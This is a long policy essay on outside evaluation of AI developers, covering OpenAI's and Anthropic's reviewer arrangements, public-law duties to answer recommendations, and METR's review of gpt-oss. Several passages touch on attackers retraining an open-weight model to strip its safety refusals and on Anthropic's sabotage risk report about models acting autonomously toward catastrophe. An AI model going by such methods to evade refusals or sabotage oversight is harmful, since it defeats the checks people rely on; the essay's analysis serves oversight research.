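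There is a decent case for this rule. The engineer may have misunderstood why the test was dropped, and a formal statement is better evidence than a remark over lunch. It also lets the public hold OpenAI accountable if the statement turns out to be false. OpenAI has some reason to cooperate, because a report listing six refusals would be embarrassing.

But the rule gives the reviewed party more power than Maxwellisation gives a criticised person, who cannot decide whether an inquiry may use a witness's evidence. Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. If only three people knew about the dropped test, OpenAI could easily guess which of them had talked.

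Employees may be especially cautious because of a dispute at OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the two sides give incompatible reasons for the firings. The former employees say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and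 denies that it has abandoned its commitment to outside evaluation.

Neither side has published anything that settles the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since a conversation with an outside researcher about a security incident is likely to involve sensitive information. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but that has not happened. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and it signed its new agreement the following month.

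The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That effect doesn't depend on whose account is right. An employee who has watched this dispute has good reason to say less to an assessor unless OpenAI makes clear what staff may discuss. At Anthropic, encouraging staff to treat METR's team as colleagues should help, though employees will probably wait to see what happens to the first person who passes on damaging information.

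### Altman's September pledge

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access." Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI's November terms fall well short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio). Only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, she said, and none can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. Ordinary employees, by contrast, can chat with colleagues without permission. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell reviewers what they are missing.

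Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's conclusions carefully, but these details come largely from the announcements.

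Mowshowitz makes perhaps the most important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo could find no sign of subversion in any model even if OpenAI had broken a promise to delay releases until certain tests were complete. Checking for such a breach would be outside Apollo's scope, however good its access.

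Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni says outside assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already publicly promised access.

OpenAI answers that it is giving assessors "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible.

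The critics are right about the pledge. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it has started with something smaller, but it does not show that employees have only a few weeks or months of access to selected records. The lack of an industry standard is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had no standard to follow a month earlier and gave METR considerably more. Still, these are serious researchers investigating important questions, and OpenAI had no legal duty to invite them. Nathan Calvin criticised the METR agreement as extremely narrow, but he also called the collaborations reasonable if they prove to be a first step. The follow-up with Transluce and the unfinished agreement on monitoring will be early tests of whether they are.

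### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers can use their control over access as leverage, and that evaluators know their privileged position has a downside.

Payment from developers can make reviewers more dependent on them. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models and tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public institutions as METR's funders. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Yet it has admitted softening its approach to redactions for the sake of its relationships. Although METR is financially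 independent of the developers, it still needs their permission to examine their internal models.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consultancy, raises the more familiar problem of a company paying its own reviewer. In September Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

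Accenture also appears to have other business with Anthropic. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026), describes Accenture as a customer for Anthropic's coding product and a partner that helps other companies deploy its models. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may be one, because a consultancy that has installed a model in dozens of offices will know about failures that a laboratory test would miss. But if the consultancy wrote a damning report, it would have to explain it to the clients it had advised to buy the model.

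Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, so it might pass a strict test of dependence. A better test is whether Faculty's staff could publish a finding that would cost the rest of Accenture money. That is unclear while Anthropic is still working out Faculty's access and publication rights.

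Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, though a company that has recently discussed a sale with a developer may not want to rule out a future one.

Pooled funding would make a reviewer's next fee depend less on a favourable report. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone outside those companies would assign the reviewers. The assignment matters more than the pooling, because if Anthropic could still pick its reviewer and have the fund pay, a reviewer who wanted more work would still have to please Anthropic.

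Evaluators have tried to improve their position by bargaining together. In September they published an open letter calling for minimum conditions of independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In October METR published more specific proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR's contract with Anthropic meets much of this, but OpenAI's approved lists of staff are hard to reconcile with private interviews.

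A shared minimum helps only if evaluators are willing to refuse work that falls below it. METR accepted a narrower assessment at OpenAI than the one it had proposed. That was probably sensible, since a limited assessment of the company's largest training run is better than none. But it also showed OpenAI that it could get METR's name on a smaller project.

### Who reviews the reviewers

Reviewers also make mistakes, and outsiders have trouble finding them. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The public knows this because the researchers disclosed it. Few people outside OpenAI could have checked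 their work against the original records, and OpenAI was not a neutral judge.

Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed an "auditor of auditors" to fill this gap. Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance that an audit might provide, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such levels would at least stop a developer from describing a six-week study of selected tests in the same terms as a long investigation with full access.

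A body that accredits auditors could inspect their working papers in confidence. In the Hugging Face case, it might have compared a sample of the AI agents' conclusions with the transcripts. It could also check for undeclared interests. This would make the reviewer accountable for its process to a body other than the developer that hired it.

One objection to accreditation is that it is too early. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, and METR described its own pilot as a process with "no established template." An accreditor that wrote detailed rules now might force auditors to keep using methods after researchers had found them inadequate. It could partly avoid this by starting with rules on conduct, such as disclosing redactions and conflicts of interest, which are unlikely to go out of date when the models change.

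The accreditor would also have trouble finding independent staff, because most people qualified to judge METR's work are likely to have ties to METR, a similar organisation or a developer. Cooling-off periods, like those in OpenAI's protocols for its assessors, can limit conflicts when people change jobs, but they also shrink an already small pool of candidates. The accreditor would also need funding, and if developers or auditors provided it, the accreditor would have the same independence problem as the auditors it oversees.

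Some critics cite conflicts of interest in accountancy to reject private auditing and argue that only state regulation is adequate. Accountancy does show that accreditation can leave such conflicts in place. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it approved Enron's accounts, but it still had an interest in keeping a lucrative client. A state regulator would need the same scarce experts, however, and could hire METR or Faculty to do the work, so the main gain would be that the developer no longer chose the reviewers.

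Accreditation also does not bind the developer. An accreditor can punish a careless auditor, but it cannot make OpenAI share its Slack messages. It could influence developers indirectly by refusing to accredit any auditor that signed away the right to disclose limits on its access. Developers could then no longer find an accredited auditor willing to give up that right, but they could still hire an unaccredited one unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required accreditation.

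## The duty to respond to recommendations in public law

Contracts between AI developers and outside reviewers mostly settle what the reviewer may see and publish. What the developer must do once the report arrives is a separate matter, and public law has more experience of it. Several statutes leave a decision-maker free to decline a recommendation but oblige it to respond. From weakest to strongest, the possibilities are roughly these:

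1. **No duty.** The decision-maker may answer or ignore the recommendation as it likes.
2. **A reply by a deadline.** Silence becomes a breach of the law, and everyone knows when it began.
3. **A reply with reasons.** The decision-maker has to explain a refusal, which gives critics something to dispute.
4. **Reasons that a court will test.** A judge can set aside a refusal if the reasons are bad enough.
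5. **A public plan.** A decision-maker that accepts a recommendation has to publish what it will do and by when, so outsiders can notice if it stops halfway.

Laws often combine these duties, and a law can require a plan that no court will examine. In the two-week case, the developer has no duty to respond. A deadline for responding would only require it to write "We decline". A duty to give reasons would require it to add that the delivery contracts mattered more, and a court might then ask whether the executives had considered the missing tests before they refused. If the developer had accepted the two weeks and published a schedule, outsiders could have seen that it stopped after four days.

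### Recommendations that nobody has to answer

New Zealand's coroners can recommend changes, but the organisations they address need not follow the recommendations or explain why they refuse. Radio New Zealand's *Calls for coroner recommendations to be enforced* (2026) describes the aftermath of the death of Graeme Rabbits, a construction worker in Auckland. In January 2018 he parked a telehandler (a cross between a crane and a forklift) on a slope. The parking brake failed as he attached a tow rope, and the machine rolled onto him. The coroner, Erin Woolley, found that this type of brake was inherently unsafe and made several recommendations, many of them to the NZ Transport Agency.

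The agency responded by disputing the finding, saying the brake is safe if people use, service and test it correctly. It also announced warning labels, a new safety video and free workshops for technicians. It said some of the coroner's recommendations matched work it was already doing, while others required extra action.

Rabbits's father, Selwyn, wants a formal register of recommendations and responses. A description of a work programme, such as the agency gave in its answer, can be sincere and still leave outsiders unsure which recommendations it omits. A register would require the organisation to answer each recommendation separately and so admit which ones it rejects.

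### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales have had a stronger system since 2013. Until 1980, coroners and juries could add riders, which were comments meant to prevent future deaths. According to *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, coroners, but not juries, then received a power to report dangers to people who might act on them. In 2013 this power became a duty, and recipients were required to reply in writing.

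*Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the Judiciary of England and Wales' guidance for coroners, explains that a coroner must make a report when an investigation raises a concern about a continuing risk of death and the coroner believes that somebody should act. The recipient must by law reply within 56 days, unless the coroner extends the period. The reply must either describe the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes no action.

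These reports contain no recommendations in the strict sense. The coroner's function is "to identify points of concern, not to prescribe solutions." A coroner in the two-week case would have reported that nobody had tested the model on long tasks and that the developer should act, without mentioning two weeks. The developer could not then dismiss the concern merely by showing that two weeks was too long. However, an evasive reply would be harder to identify, because the report would give no specific remedy to compare it with.

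Very little happens if the recipient of a coroner's report doesn't reply. The coroner's role ends when the report is sent, and chasing a missing reply or asking for more detail would exceed the coroner's powers. The coroner can write to the bereaved family to say that the recipient has broken the law, but should do so in neutral terms. The coroner may also copy that letter to the recipient, which might prompt a late reply. If a reply is vague, the coroner can forward it to somebody who may find it useful, such as a regulator.

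The Chief Coroner, Judge Alexia Durran, defends this limit in her report for 2024 by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators" (Chief Coroner, 2025). She also acknowledges that, without enforcement, replies do not always arrive. Her argument is a fair reason for coroners not to enforce the duty, but it doesn't explain why nobody else does. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could chase replies instead.

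Durran instead names organisations that missed the deadline in a public list, which she first published on 31 December 2024 and has updated every six months since. An entry comes off the list once a response arrives, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' web page *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

### How many reports go unanswered

Estimates of how many reports lack replies differ widely. Patient Safety Learning carries an analysis by the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, covering more than 5,000 reports over about 12 years. The project found no reply to 1,495 of them (28 per cent) and only partial replies to another 741 (14 per cent). For 2024, the Chief Coroner counted 713 reports, of which 16 (about 2 per cent) still lacked at least one reply when her annual report went to press.

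Studies of particular causes of death have found even lower response rates than the tracker. Bawden (2025), in *Coroners' advice after maternal deaths often ignored*, reports a King's College London study of 29 coroners' reports on pregnant women and new mothers who died between 2013 and 2023. The newspaper described nearly two-thirds as "ignored". More exactly, the researchers found published replies from 20 of the 53 organisations the coroners had addressed.

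Response rates also depend on who receives the report. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of deaths linked to blood-thinning drugs, records 60 replies to the 118 reports sent to NHS bodies, but only five replies to the 17 sent to government bodies and four to the 21 sent to professional bodies. The last two groups are small, so their exact rates are unreliable. Still, a professional body that did not treat the patient may find it easier to regard the report as somebody else's responsibility.

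Different counting methods explain some of the gap between 28 per cent and 2 per cent. The maternal deaths study treated a reply as missing if it was not on the judiciary's website, even if a coroner had received it and never forwarded it. The Chief Coroner's staff instead asked coroners' offices what they had received. Her figure also includes replies that came after she had named the late organisations. Without that prompting, the true rate of non-response in 2024 was probably well above 2 per cent, though it may never have been as high as the studies suggest.

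Naming organisations that have not responded seems to work to some extent, given the replies that followed the first list. The list is a poor guide to the trend, though. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) shows only three reports for the half-year to mid-June 2026, but it still shows 25 for 2024, while her annual report gives 16. Viggers (2025), in *Prevention of future deaths reports*, a guide for healthcare providers, adds that some organisations appeared on the list by mistake. Seven of the 25 entries for 2024 name the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for coroner policy and, if those entries are correct, was among the worst at answering.

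Organisations can also reply without changing anything. In the maternal deaths study, 16 of the 20 organisations that replied said they had made changes, such as new local policies or more training, but organisations with changes to report may be more likely to reply. *Coroners Are Judges, Not Regulators* (2026), the law firm Weightmans' summary of the Chief Coroner's latest annual report, gives a total of 647 reports for 2025 and notes that coroners still have no power to monitor implementation.

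### Reasons for departing from advice

The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises the UK government on cutting emissions. The committee reports to Parliament each summer on the government's progress, and the government must lay a response to the points in the report before Parliament by 15 October. Such deadlines are fairly common in public law. For example, the US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to recommendations from federal accident investigators.

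The Act requires more when the government sets a carbon budget, a cap on the country's emissions over five years. The Secretary of State must take the committee's advice into account and publish reasons if the cap differs from the one the committee recommended. This duty is hard to evade because both caps are numbers. A minister can say that the government "broadly accepts" a recommendation to improve home insulation and then do very little, but anyone can see whether the government's cap matches the committee's.

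The government set the fourth, fifth and sixth carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended, so ministers did not have to give reasons for choosing different ones. The prospect of having to explain a departure may have discouraged them, or they may simply have agreed with the committee, but it is unclear from the record which explanation is right.

English law imposes no general duty to explain a decision after a consultation, according to the Consultation Institute's *A duty to explain?*. But where there is a duty to give reasons, courts expect a fuller explanation from a decision-maker who overrules someone who has studied the matter. The institute quotes Lord Lewison's remark in a 2016 planning case that previous decisions require "fuller reasons" when the decision-maker disagrees with a considered and recent recommendation.

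Scottish ministers failed to meet this standard in 2015. They had approved a freight terminal at Mossend in North Lanarkshire against the recommendation of the reporter they had appointed to investigate the proposal. The law required them to publish their reasons. The Court of Session found that their letter was not intelligible enough to justify overturning the reporter's clear and reasoned recommendations. The court ruled on the explanation rather than the terminal, and might well have upheld the decision if the letter had been clearer.

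### The ombudsman cases

English courts have scrutinised refusals most closely when the reviewer is an ombudsman. Their approach depends on whether the decision-maker rejected the ombudsman's finding that a public body had acted badly or the recommendation about how to put it right. In *Gallagher & Anor, R (on the application of) v Basildon District Council* (2010), the High Court discussed the main earlier decisions.

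The first, *Bradley*, concerned several thousand private-sector employees who lost their final-salary pensions when their schemes closed without enough money. Landmark Chambers explains that the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates central government, reported in March 2006 that official leaflets had encouraged people to stay in company schemes without warning them that their pensions were at risk. The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions rejected her findings.

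The judge who first heard the case held that the finding about the leaflets bound the minister unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The Court of Appeal relaxed this test in 2008, holding that a minister may reject an ombudsman's finding, but only for "cogent reasons". Believing that there was no maladministration (bad administration by a public body) is not enough. The minister still lost on the leaflets. New Law Journal reports that the court held his rejection of a finding of maladministration to be irrational.

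The second case followed the near-collapse of Equitable Life, the UK's oldest mutual life assurance company. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found maladministration by the public bodies that regulated it and recommended a compensation scheme. In January 2009, the government rejected some of her findings and proposed a more limited scheme. The title of her report *Injustice unremedied* strongly suggests that she considered this response inadequate.

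A group representing about 21,000 current and former policyholders took the government to court. Pinsent Masons' *Equitable Life policyholders claim court victory* reports that the court ruled the government had failed to give cogent reasons for dismissing findings, but left its compensation scheme in place. HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of Equitable Life* records that the government then accepted additional findings.

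The court declined to define "cogent", though it gave some guidance. The ombudsman's findings were harder to reject because her investigation had been complex, she had taken expert advice, including from actuaries, and the public bodies had had ample opportunity to put their side. A government would be in a better position to reject such findings if it could show a mistake of fact or law, or had done further work of its own. For her recommendation of a compensation scheme, the court applied only the ordinary test of irrationality, which is roughly whether any reasonable authority could have made the decision.

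### Basildon and the £300

*Gallagher* involved much less money. Paula Gallagher and Mary McCarthy were Travellers living on an unauthorised site in Basildon, Essex. In 2006, as part of a planning dispute, they gave the council their children's names, ages, medical details and school records. The council put this information in a committee report, handed it out at a public meeting and posted it on its website.

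The local government ombudsman found maladministration and recommended an apology and £300 for each woman. The council apologised but refused to pay. The ombudsman issued a second report, and the full council refused again. After the women went to court, the council reconsidered and gave its reasons: money would not undo the worry, the council had corrected its mistake immediately, and the consequences the women feared had not happened.

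The women's lawyers argued that the council needed cogent reasons to reject a recommendation, as a minister would to reject a finding. They said ministers have to defend themselves in Parliament, while nobody holds a council to account in the same way. The judge, Kenneth Parker, disagreed because Parliament had given the ombudsman power to make recommendations without making them binding or requiring cogent reasons for refusal. The only express sanction was local publicity, and voters could decide whether the council had behaved acceptably.

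He nevertheless quashed the council's refusal as irrational. The ombudsman had recommended what lawyers call a "botheration payment", a modest sum for serious distress that nobody can reverse. The council objected that the money would not undo the distress, but such payments are not meant to. The council had also failed to acknowledge its maladministration or the distress it had caused, and it had not argued that £600 was too much to spend.

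The council's lawyer argued that refusing to follow the ombudsman's recommendation of payment must be lawful, because nobody could have challenged the council for not paying if the ombudsman had never recommended it. The judge called this argument "logically attractive" but wrong, because the ombudsman had long experience and a consistent set of principles for remedies, which the court could take into account. A non-binding recommendation therefore has some legal effect, since it is something specific that the decision-maker must rationally address.

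The legal position after these cases depends on the recipient as well as on what it rejects.

| Recipient | Ombudsman's finding | Ombudsman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | May reject it for cogent reasons | May refuse unless the refusal is irrational |
| Local council | Must accept it unless a court quashes it | May refuse unless the refusal is irrational |

Winning in court has limited benefit because the judge sends the decision back to the council, which may refuse again with better reasons. The judge in *Gallagher* also said that the court may look closely at any reasons a council gives, which could lead a council with a cautious lawyer to say as little as possible. However, a court may infer from complete silence that the council had no good reason to refuse.

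### Why courts guard findings more closely

An ombudsman makes a finding after reading the files and hearing both sides. A minister who merely prefers a different version of events has usually done neither, and if the minister could reject a finding on preference alone, the investigation would have achieved little. The judge in *Gallagher* recognised that "maladministration" is partly a matter of judgement, but thought the ombudsman unusually well equipped to make that judgement after seeing the workings of many councils.

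Recommendations leave more room for honest disagreement because there may be several ways to remedy an injustice, and most of them use public money that the decision-maker could spend on something else. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took the same view in a consultation paper that the judge cited. It thought that binding recommendations would move arguments about resources into the courts and damage cooperation between ombudsmen and public bodies.

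Under these principles, the executives in the two-week case could refuse the delay because of its cost, but they could not reject the finding just because they felt confident in the model. An overlooked folder of long-task results would be a cogent reason to reject it.

The weaker protection for recommendations rests on the assumption that another forum will judge the refusal. For ministers that forum is Parliament. Oxford University Press' *Ombudsmen* notes that the judges in *Bradley* said a minister must justify refusing a remedy "in the parliamentary arena." The assumption is less secure for councils. The women in *Gallagher* belonged to an unpopular minority whom the council was trying to move from their site, and after an early refusal its deputy leader told the local newspaper that "compensation culture has gone too far." It was not obvious that Basildon's voters would punish the council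 for withholding £600 from the women. The judge was probably right about what the statute meant, but publicity does little to help people whom the public dislikes.

Councils now very rarely reject the local government ombudsman's reports. They once rejected nearly 10 per cent of them, but by 2010 the rate had fallen to about 0.6 per cent of cases, according to the High Court. The judge thought developments in case law may have contributed. That is plausible, but the statute also changed over the period, and councils may have become more willing to settle.

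### A public plan for carrying it out

A decision-maker can avoid all these arguments by accepting a recommendation and then neglecting it. The US rules for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board address this. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The board cannot order the department to change anything, but its recommendations start a public timetable.

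The Secretary of Energy has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation in whole or in part, though the board can extend the deadline. The Secretary publishes the response in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If the Secretary rejects any of the recommendation, the board may reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary must then make a final decision, publish it with the reasoning, and report both to committees in Congress.

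If the Secretary accepts any part of a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days from the final decision to send the board a plan for carrying out that part, and normally a year to complete the work. If the department needs longer, it must tell Congress why. The Secretary must also report to the President and Congress if the cost makes a recommendation impracticable.

The plan gives the board fixed commitments to check, and if the department accepts only part of a recommendation, it must identify the parts it is refusing. But the department writes the plan, so it could accept an ambitious recommendation and then commit to something smaller. The procedure also takes months, which suits an ageing plutonium building better than an AI model due for release within days, although a developer could publish a plan in days.

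The Climate Change Act imposes similar duties for carbon budgets. Once a budget is law, the government has to prepare policies for meeting it and report them to Parliament. Courts can enforce these duties, and the High Court ruled against the government over its plans in 2022 and 2024.

### Comply or explain

A comply-or-explain rule requires a decision-maker to follow a recommendation or publish reasons for not doing so. The EU applies a version of this to audited online platforms, but the best evidence about such rules comes from British companies. The UK's corporate governance code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A listed company may combine the jobs if it explains why to its shareholders.

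The obvious weakness is that a company can give an empty explanation. It could write that its board "considers the present arrangements appropriate to the company's needs", which would fit any company and any departure from the code. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, over the period 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations.

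Compliance may have risen partly because some companies came to agree with the code, and partly because others found complying easier than explaining themselves, even where the code did not suit them.

The problem continued after the study. In February 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, published advice on improving the quality of explanations. It asked companies to give the background, a convincing rationale, the risks of their approach and how they were addressing them, and to say when they expected to comply. A regulator's advice is weaker evidence than a count of bad explanations, but it suggests that companies were still failing to give a convincing rationale.

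Defenders of comply or explain reply that it exists to accommodate good exceptions. A small company with a gifted founder may do better with one person as both chair and chief executive, and a strict rule would forbid that for no benefit. In a companion paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies departing from the code for genuine reasons outperformed all the others. This supports the case for flexibility but does not show that explaining improves performance, since well-run companies may have better reasons and describe them more clearly.

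Some refusals are sensible, as the defenders say, but an explanation helps only if somebody reads it and can object. Shareholders are supposed to do this for the governance code, but the study suggests that many did not. Boilerplate is easier to spot in a response to an outside reviewer than in an explanation under a general code, because the reviewer's recommendations concern one organisation and one set of facts. For example, "We considered our testing proportionate" plainly does not answer a finding that nobody had tested the model on long tasks.

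The reviewer is often best placed to point out that a reply is empty. The local government ombudsman could publish a second report when Basildon's first answer was unsatisfactory, and the nuclear safety board can reaffirm a recommendation that the Secretary has rejected. A coroner who receives an empty reply, however, has no power to ask for a better one.

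## How AI developers have answered outside reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered reviews by METR. OpenAI once replied to a list of recommendations, adopting some and giving reasons for refusing others. Anthropic has more often revised the document METR was reviewing or responded in a public statement.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain such a model to get around its safety refusals, and that the company could not then add safeguards or withdraw it. A flaw in the safety tests would therefore be very hard to correct after release.

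To test what an attacker could do with the model, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it (trained them further on selected data) to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It wanted to know whether they could reach "High" capability, a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. METR and other outside reviewers examined the method. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another model, o4-mini, then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

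METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. Of the 17, seven were about elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), six were for additional tests, three were requests for information, and one was for a safeguard. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judged whether the model had reached High capability.

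OpenAI's guidelines limited METR to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI in 14 business days with data it could obtain. A request for two more weeks of testing would have met the time limit, but a request for a month would not. METR also made a recommendation on safeguards, probably because an earlier version of the guidelines had allowed them, and OpenAI did not implement it.

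The time limit is reasonable if the aim is to improve the tests before a fixed date, since later advice could not be used. But it ruled out anything that would take longer than about three weeks, however serious the gap. METR also did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively and publish the result. This is a realistic concern because anyone can download the model.

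### What OpenAI changed

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting in biology. Each of the 108 questions in OpenAI's version describes a laboratory procedure with a planted error and the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test might determine whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

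OpenAI did a lot of work in response to these recommendations, which had to fit into 14 business days. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models performed, so the company corrected it and reran every model. It also trained the attacker's copies on biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, to give them practice at similar tasks. It built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories, and had 12 people with PhDs take it for comparison.

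METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six high-urgency recommendations, but it seems to have graded generously. For example, METR had asked for charts in both biology and cybersecurity showing how results improve when a model gets more computing power at test time. OpenAI reported adding charts for both, but METR found them for only one test in the published paper. It still counted the recommendation as implemented.

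OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR does not explain the difference. It most likely comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR listed as only partly addressed.

### OpenAI's reasons for refusing

OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted the remaining recommendations. It also published replies to its outside reviewers in an appendix to the model card. The replies list ten changes and three refusals without identifying which reviewer had made each request.

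OpenAI declined a recommendation to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best result. It said it had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from repeating all of them.

Outside reviewers recommended that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High capability, because the test reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same warning signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for that release.

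The third recommendation was to estimate how much an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests.

These are proper reasons, because each gives the specific recommendation an answer that another expert could dispute. OpenAI's last reply is a fair objection to the proposed method, but it doesn't settle how much an open model would help someone a closed model had refused.

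The appendix is also similar to the register that Selwyn Rabbits wanted in New Zealand, in which an organisation has to answer recommendations one by one, but it is incomplete. OpenAI says it declined eight of METR's recommendations, and it has published only three refusals. Even if all three were replies to METR, its reasons for declining the other five remain private.

OpenAI responded to another reviewer, SecureBio, by running its own comparisons. SecureBio had found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. This finding was inconvenient because OpenAI wanted to know whether its release would put new biological capabilities into public hands. OpenAI found that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had reached a similar level to its fine-tuned model. Further investigation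 is a better answer than disagreement alone, as the High Court recognised in the Equitable Life case. However, OpenAI's comparisons were internal, and they supported the release it was planning.

### The request for clear thresholds

METR's main unresolved recommendation was that OpenAI publish and justify clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI said it decides through "a holistic process" that takes into account test results, threats and available safeguards.

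The model card shows why METR wanted something more exact. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 per cent, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Without knowing which score marks the danger level, a reader cannot tell whether the models stayed below it on that test.

When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that it can't be moved afterwards. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or its procedure for registering them, so outsiders still had to trust that it had not moved the thresholds.

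There is a reasonable case for leaving room for judgement, because ProtocolQA overstated performance until OpenAI corrected it, and a rigid rule based on the faulty version could have put a model in the wrong class. But OpenAI could publish a threshold and still depart from it if it explained why, as under a comply-or-explain rule. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that relies on them.

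METR published its account of the review in October 2025 and needed OpenAI's approval to do so. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The reference had been in METR's description of how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change.

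The edit was small, but it affected the one high-urgency recommendation that METR regarded as unfinished. Comparing a draft with the final version is one of the best ways to tell whether a recommendation changed anything. Researchers need to circulate drafts without defending every sentence they cut, but OpenAI could probably have let METR describe the relevant change without releasing the draft.

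### Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed written arguments about risk. The first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing severe risks. It concludes that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report.

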